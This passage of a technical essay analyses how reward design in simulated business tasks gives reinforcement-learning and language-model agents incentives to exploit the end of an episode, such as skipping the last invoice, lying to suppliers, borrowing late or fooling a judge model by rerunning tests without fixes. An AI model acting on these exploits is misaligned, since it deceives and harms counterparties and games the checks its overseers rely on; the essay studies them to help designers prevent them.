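Counting the future can also increase the reward for some lies. The invented quote from the earlier example, which saves $10 an order, saves only $20 when two orders remain in the run. If the score includes the value of later trade, the savings on orders after the end also count. The supplier may discover the lie and stop trading, but the estimate of later trade will reflect that risk only if the simulator includes it.

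Ending the score on a fixed date can leave out obligations that fall due later. In the factory simulation of Wodecki and colleagues, a customer order that is overdue when the run ends incurs a penalty for lost sales. An order due one period later incurs none, even if the factory has no parts to fill it, so a controller can neglect such orders. With a run-off period, the due date would arrive and the simulator could charge the penalty.

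To cover the remaining harms, the simulator would have to record each false statement and each loss to a counterparty, and subtract a penalty for each, whether or not anyone complains. The designer has to supply this rule about how to treat people, since no estimate of future profit will produce it.

### Whose management should the estimate assume?

The value of a business depends on who runs it next. In reinforcement learning, this value is usually calculated as if the agent will keep following its current policy. If that policy neglects customers, treating them well can appear almost worthless.

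Suppose a neglected customer brings in $1 a day and has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each payment, so the customer is worth $10. Good support costs 50 cents a day and reduces that chance to 1 per cent, which makes the customer worth $50. An agent that currently neglects its customers will estimate that a customer given one day of good support is worth 50 cents plus 0.99 × $10, or $10.40. That is a gain of only 40 cents, although permanent good support would gain $40. An ideal learner would still notice the 40 cents, adopt the better policy and then revise its estimates upward, but a real learner with noisy scores might never notice so small a difference.

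Other players can make an agent's low estimate of a relationship's value come true. A supplier that expects the agent to default will refuse credit. The relationship will then be worth as little as the agent estimated, so the agent has little reason to protect it.

A fixed caretaker avoids this circularity and lets a designer compare different agents by the same standard. But it may undervalue a business that needs skilled management. An agent might negotiate complicated contracts with 20 suppliers that a simple ordering rule couldn't handle, and it would lose points for the caretaker's mistakes. Scoring the same final states under two or three caretakers would show how much the result depends on the choice of caretaker.

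The calculation can also be circular, because v(s) depends on v(s′), which may depend on v(s). De Asis and colleagues explain that such estimates can become unstable when a learner approximates them, for example with a neural network, and trains on data from a different policy. Their recursion, described earlier, avoids this by keeping a separate estimate for each number of steps left, so that no estimate depends on itself. For a simulated business, however, this brings back an end date, because a 100-day estimate is the value of trading for 100 more days and then closing.

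### A run-off period also ends

Any run-off period has the same limitation. With a discount factor γ and rewards no larger than R a day, De Asis and colleagues show that a forecast covering h days can miss at most

γʰ · R/(1 − γ)

of the full value. Take γ as 0.99 a day and R as $100. The whole future is then worth at most $10,000. A 60-day run-off could miss as much as $5,470 of it, and a 365-day run-off could miss $255. To be sure of missing less than 1 per cent, the run-off would have to last 459 days, longer than the year it was supposed to correct.

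Debts need much less time, because they have due dates. If the longest credit terms are 90 days and suppliers can seize overdue money after another 30, a run-off of a little over 120 days will cover every unpaid invoice. The simulator would also have to reject any contract with a later payment date, or an agent could ask for 150 days' credit and owe nothing until after the run-off ends. The agent must also have no control over the business during the run-off. If it could still decide which bills to pay, the run would have a later last day, and the agent could default then.

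## Does paying rewards at every step remove it?

Rewarding the agent at every step does not remove the incentive to exploit the end of the episode if the rewards only add up to the final score. It can remove the incentive if some rewards depend on the agent's conduct, such as a penalty each time it leaves a due bill unpaid. The designer then has to decide what counts as a breach, detect it, and set a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain.

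### Weekly profits add up to the final balance

Write W(t) for the agent's wealth at the end of week t, and let each week's reward be the change in wealth. Over 52 weeks the rewards add up to

[W(1) − W(0)] + [W(2) − W(1)] + … + [W(52) − W(51)] = W(52) − W(0)

If each week's reward is the change in balance, the rewards add up to the final balance minus the starting balance, because the balances in between cancel. All policies start with the same balance, so the total reward ranks them exactly as the final balance does. The best plan is still to pay every invoice except the last.

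Discounting breaks the cancellation. With a discount factor γ, the total over T weeks is

γᵀ⁻¹·W(T) − W(0) + (1 − γ)·[W(1) + γ·W(2) + … + γᵀ⁻²·W(T−1)]

Unlike a discounted terminal reward, the last term gives the agent a reason to have money early. The earlier investment costs $1,000 and returns $1,500 after 300 days. With daily rewards and a daily γ of 0.99, the $1,500 counts for only $74, so the agent declines, although investing would have added $500 to its final balance. Trainers can avoid this distortion by not discounting. *EPO* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, was tested with γ at 1.

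With discounting, the agent still skips the last invoice, because in week 52 skipping it earns $400 and paying it earns nothing. If the weekly discount factor γ is below 8/9, the agent defaults even earlier, in the first week. This is the same threshold as when the episode ends at a random time.

Weekly rewards make learning easier, including learning the exploit. In the earlier example, luck gave final balances a standard deviation of $2,000, so a $400 gain was a fifth of the noise. If each of the 52 weeks contributes equally and independently to that luck, profit in the last week alone has a standard deviation of about $277. For an algorithm that compares runs on week 52 alone, the gain is 1.4 times the noise, and detecting it takes roughly a fiftieth as many runs.

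### Shaping that leaves the best plan alone

Designers often want to add hints as well, such as a small reward for finding a cheaper supplier, but arbitrary hints can teach the wrong behavior. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer player that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′

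γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them. The agent gains reward when it enters a state with a high potential and loses the same amount when it leaves, so going round in circles earns it nothing. Apart from rescaling the rewards, this is the only kind of change that is safe in every task. Other hints may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that they are. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that potential-based rewards have the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates, so they change where learning starts but not its goal.

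Episodes that end need an extra condition, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derived by adding up the hints over a run. As with weekly profits, everything in the middle cancels. If U is the original return of a run that goes from state s(0) to state s(N), the shaped return is

U + γᴺ·Φ(s(N)) − Φ(s(0))

The agent's actions affect the potential of the final state but not that of the starting state. In Grześ's counterexample, one exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ above about 0.1, the shaped agent prefers the exit with no reward. The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run stops, even if it stops because it reached a fixed number of steps. Omitting the last shaping reward isn't enough, because the states just before the end can have the same misleading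 potentials.

*HarnessMDP* (2026) proves an undiscounted version of this for language-model agents. The potential may also change over time, as long as it is zero at the end. Weekly profits are a special case. If the designer starts with a reward for the final balance, uses current wealth as the potential and sets it to zero at the end, each week's total reward equals the change in wealth.

How shaping affects the last invoice depends on the condition. Suppose a supplier has a potential of $500 throughout the year if it still delivers and zero if it has stopped. The table shows the agent's total undiscounted reward in week 52 for three choices of a still-delivering supplier's potential at the end of the run.

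| Potential at the end if the supplier still delivers | Pay the last invoice | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$500 | −$100 |
| $300 | −$200 | −$100 |
| $500 | $0 | −$100 |

If the final potential is zero, skipping is $400 better than paying, as it was without shaping. Paying is better only if the final potential is above $400. A non-zero final potential amounts to a continuation value, so it can fix the incentive, but an agent can also inflate it.

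*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning in tasks where only reaching a goal earns a reward. With a final potential of zero, all runs that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. Keeping it non-zero gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that guarantee for a scheme whose hints add up to a bonus on the model's final response. Grześ's condition doesn't cover such a bonus, because the bonus depends on the final state.

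The theorem also limits what a designer can achieve by scoring conduct. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a language model gives each state a score between 0 and 1, and the scores serve as a potential so that bad scores can't change the best policy. If the scores instead measured how well the agent treats its suppliers, and the final potential were zero, they would not affect whether the best plan includes a default. A conduct reward can deter a default only by changing which policy is best, which potential-based shaping is designed to prevent.

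### Sharing out the final score

Much recent work on long tasks tries to give language models more feedback than a single reward at the end. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls this the field's central technical problem, because a final reward becomes a sparser and noisier guide to each step as tasks get longer.

Many methods derive step-level feedback from the final outcome. *SALT* (2025) keeps the single final reward and compares runs to work out how much credit each step deserves. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) tests two simpler schemes for comparison, one that divides the final reward between turns at random and one that asks a judge model how much each turn contributed. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's attention, the internal weights that link each word it writes to earlier text, to estimate which steps mattered to the final response.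 It then rewards or penalises those steps depending on how the run's outcome compares with a running average. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this method improved results at every checkpoint and cut interactions with the environment by 29.9 per cent.

None of this gives the agent a new reason to pay. If skipping the invoice raises the final balance, ordinary GRPO spreads the credit over everything the model wrote that year, while a more accurate method would concentrate it on the skipped payment. That might avoid reinforcing steps that didn't help, such as polite emails sent in June, but the model would learn to skip the payment sooner.

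Researchers appear to have judged these methods mostly on task success and efficiency, and none appear to have measured whether step-level rewards change how agents behave near the end of an episode. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn reward hacking to future work, and cites signs that it may be worse in long tasks, where a model can exploit the reward through a series of actions.

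### Charging for a breach

The simplest reward that does change the incentive includes a penalty at the moment of breach. If the simulator deducts more than $400 from the reward when the agent misses the due date of a $400 invoice, skipping the payment loses money in week 52 as in any other week. The penalty doesn't require an estimate of what the supplier's trade would be worth next year, as a continuation value does. It also protects a supplier that is about to close, whose future trade is worth nothing.

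Detection is easy for bills because the simulator keeps the ledger. But the charge doesn't cover bills due after the run ends, so the designer still has to subtract those from the score or add a run-off period.

Lies are harder to detect because detecting them requires reading the messages. Suppose a lie gains the agent $400, and a judge model catches 10 per cent of lies but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest messages. Lying raises the chance of a charge by nine percentage points, so the charge must exceed 400/0.09, or about $4,444, to make lying unprofitable on average. An agent that sends this supplier one honest message a week would then lose about $44 of its $50 weekly profit to false alarms, so it would have little reason to trade with the supplier.

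Large charges for rarely detected breaches also work badly with GRPO because, as with random run lengths, it responds to how often a lie pays rather than to the average gain. Suppose one run in a group of eight contains the lie and the runs are otherwise identical. That run gets an advantage of +2.65 if the judge misses the lie and −2.65 if the judge catches it, however large the charge. With a 10 per cent detection rate, the average advantage is +2.12, so training pushes the model towards a lie that loses money on average. The designer has to catch more than half of such lies or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

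The designer also has to decide what counts as a breach. If only broken contracts are penalized, the agent can still damage its relationships without penalty. If poor service is penalized too, the agent needs to know what level of service is acceptable, and there may be no agreed standard.

### Paying for good conduct

A designer could reward good conduct instead, for example by paying the agent for each invoice it settles. The reward would have to exceed $400 to give the agent a reason to settle the last invoice, and a reward that large is easy to abuse. If settling any invoice earns $401, the agent can split a $400 order into 400 orders of $1 each and collect $160,400 in rewards. Similarly, a reward for resolving complaints gives the agent a reason to cause complaints that are easy to resolve.

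*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. Giving a bonus only once, when the agent reaches a milestone, stops it from accumulating, but it can still change which run the agent prefers.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *Lean4AgenticRL* when they trained models to fix software and work in a computer terminal. They divided each task into stages and rewarded the agent for meeting each stage's goals. Code checked some goals and a language model judged others. They recognized that the agent might learn to satisfy the judge without making progress on the task. For example, if a goal requires repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can rerun the same test several times without fixing anything.

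They added automatic checks for such behaviour, including repeated commands and commands that do nothing. A step that fails a check is penalised, but a step that passes earns nothing, so the agent can't collect rewards by passing checks. The agent may still avoid situations where it could be penalised. For example, an agent running a business might stop offering refunds so that it can't be penalised for failing to pay one, unless the designer also penalises unreasonable refund policies.

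Wang and colleagues also kept the stage rewards small: the final outcome is worth +1 or −1, and a stage reward can shift that by at most 0.5. A step in a successful run gets at least 0.5 even if its stage failed, and a step in an unsuccessful run gets at most −0.8. This protects the main goal from a judge that the agent can fool. In a business simulation, though, a conduct reward that is always smaller than the gain from default can't prevent the default. The automatic penalties are stronger, because a step that fails a check gets −1 or less even in a successful run. But the stage rewards and penalties apply only when none of the runs in a group succeed or at least three quarters do. In other groups only the outcome counts, so a similar rule in a business simulation would leave many breaches unpunished.

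How the designer combines the scores matters too. Suppose a judge rates conduct from 0 to 10 each week. An agent that behaves perfectly for 51 weeks and gets a 0 for cheating in the last still totals 510 out of 520. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, adding up step-level scores is a primary cause of agents gaming them, and using the lowest future score instead substantially reduces the problem. Under that rule the cheating agent scores 0 for the year, but so would an honest agent that received one mistaken zero. Accurate step-level rewards also take expert knowledge and careful annotation to design, according to the survey.

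### A supply-chain reward that leaves out costs

A reward paid at every step can also create new incentives near the end, depending on what the designer omits. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, built a supply-chain simulation to test whether language models can predict how much money, time and storage they will need. The agent runs a firm that orders electronics from factories, ships them to the United States and supplies five retailers. It starts with $500,000 and no stock. An episode lasts 22 weeks, divided into 11 steps of two weeks. At each step the reward is

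revenue − storage costs − fixed costs − penalties for empty or overfull retail warehouses − $50,000 if cash is below zero

The reward leaves out the costs of making and shipping goods, interest on loans, and the fees the firm pays to get money early for bills that retailers owe, though all of these reduce the firm's cash. Lin and colleagues treat them as investment and financing costs. Production pays off four to six steps later, and they argue that including its cost would nearly reduce the task to short-term control.

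Here the reward leaves out cash, whereas in the usual problem the score counts cash and leaves out goodwill. The agent needs cash only to pay for later orders and keep its balance above zero. Suppose a device costs $60 to make and fly in, and sells for $50. Early in the run, selling it uses up money that the firm may need. Near the end, the agent has no later orders to save for, so it gains almost $50 in reward from a sale that loses the firm $10.

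The same design makes late borrowing attractive. The firm can draw up to $200,000 on a credit line, and neither the interest nor the repayment lowers the reward. The total penalty for negative cash also shrinks as the end approaches. A firm that falls below zero with six steps left and stays there loses $300,000 in reward, while one that falls below zero in the last step loses $50,000. The fastest product takes about two steps to arrive, so orders placed in roughly the last two steps can't produce sales. But these orders don't lower the reward as long as cash stays above zero, so the agent has no reason to stop placing them.

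The penalty for unfilled demand works better. It applies as soon as demand goes unfilled and is as large in step 11 as in step 1, so the agent has a reason to keep the retailers supplied until the run ends.

Lin and colleagues chose 11 steps partly to make "endgame myopia" possible to diagnose, but they report on budget predictions and don't say whether it occurred. The reward's effect on an agent would also depend on whether the agent sees it or trains on it. Lin and colleagues describe the task as maximizing cash, and an agent that took this literally would avoid the loss-making sale.

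Potential-based shaping could have kept the delay the designers wanted without making production free. The base reward would be the change in cash, and the potential would be the cost of the stock held. Buying $300 of goods would lower cash by $300 and raise the potential by $300, for a reward of zero. Selling the goods for $500 would then earn a reward of $200. The potential would drop to zero at the end, so the agent would bear the full cost of any unsold goods. This is roughly how accountants treat stock. Because the rewards would add up to the change in cash over the run, the agent would again have the ordinary incentive to wind down, and also the incentive to leave the last bill unpaid.

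Lin and colleagues also define an unused score that adds closing cash and leftover stock to the total reward. If the retailer paid in time, this score would count a sale twice, as revenue and as cash, but would count the production cost only once. The device that costs $60 to make and sells for $50 would then raise the score by about $40.

### A business with no last day

A designer can also drop the end from the objective. In the average-reward formulation of reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its long-run reward per step,

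ρ = the limit, as n grows, of E[r(1) + r(2) + … + r(n)] / n

An agent that always pays its supplier averages $50 a week. One that defaults keeps $400 once and then earns nothing from this supplier, so its average falls towards zero. Since there is no last week, paying is best in every week.

An event that happens only once doesn't change the average. This is true both of skipping the final bill of a single supplier that is about to close and of a single charge for skipping it. But if a supplier closes every ten weeks, skipping each one's last bill adds $40 a week, and the designer needs a breach charge again. Replaceable suppliers cause a similar problem. If the agent can find a new supplier k weeks after losing the old one, and the new supplier doesn't know the agent's history, the agent can default on each in turn and average 450/(k + 1) dollars a week. This is more than honest trade earns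 whenever finding a new supplier takes less than eight weeks.

This approach requires much more from a simulator than a 365-day run does. The simulator has to keep generating new customers and suppliers, and the business has to settle into a state where average profit is meaningful, because if profit grows without limit, so does the average. A language model would also have to manage notes and records that keep accumulating.

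If bankruptcy is permanent and every policy has some steady chance of going bankrupt, all policies eventually go bankrupt and have the same long-run average reward of zero. The simulator could instead give a bankrupt agent a new business with $500 and no debts. But the agent could then borrow as much as possible, go bankrupt and start again, which amounts to end-of-horizon exploitation on a date it chooses. To prevent this, the simulator would have to deduct the unpaid debts from the reward before the restart.

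Even a simulator that could run forever has to stop to produce a score. An agent that can identify the last of 52 scored weeks can raise its average by $7.69 a week by skipping the last invoice. Over 520 weeks, the gain shrinks to 77 cents a week but doesn't disappear. Training with GRPO has the same problem because it compares runs of finite length. The designer has to either hide from the agent which weeks are scored or estimate the value of what comes after them.
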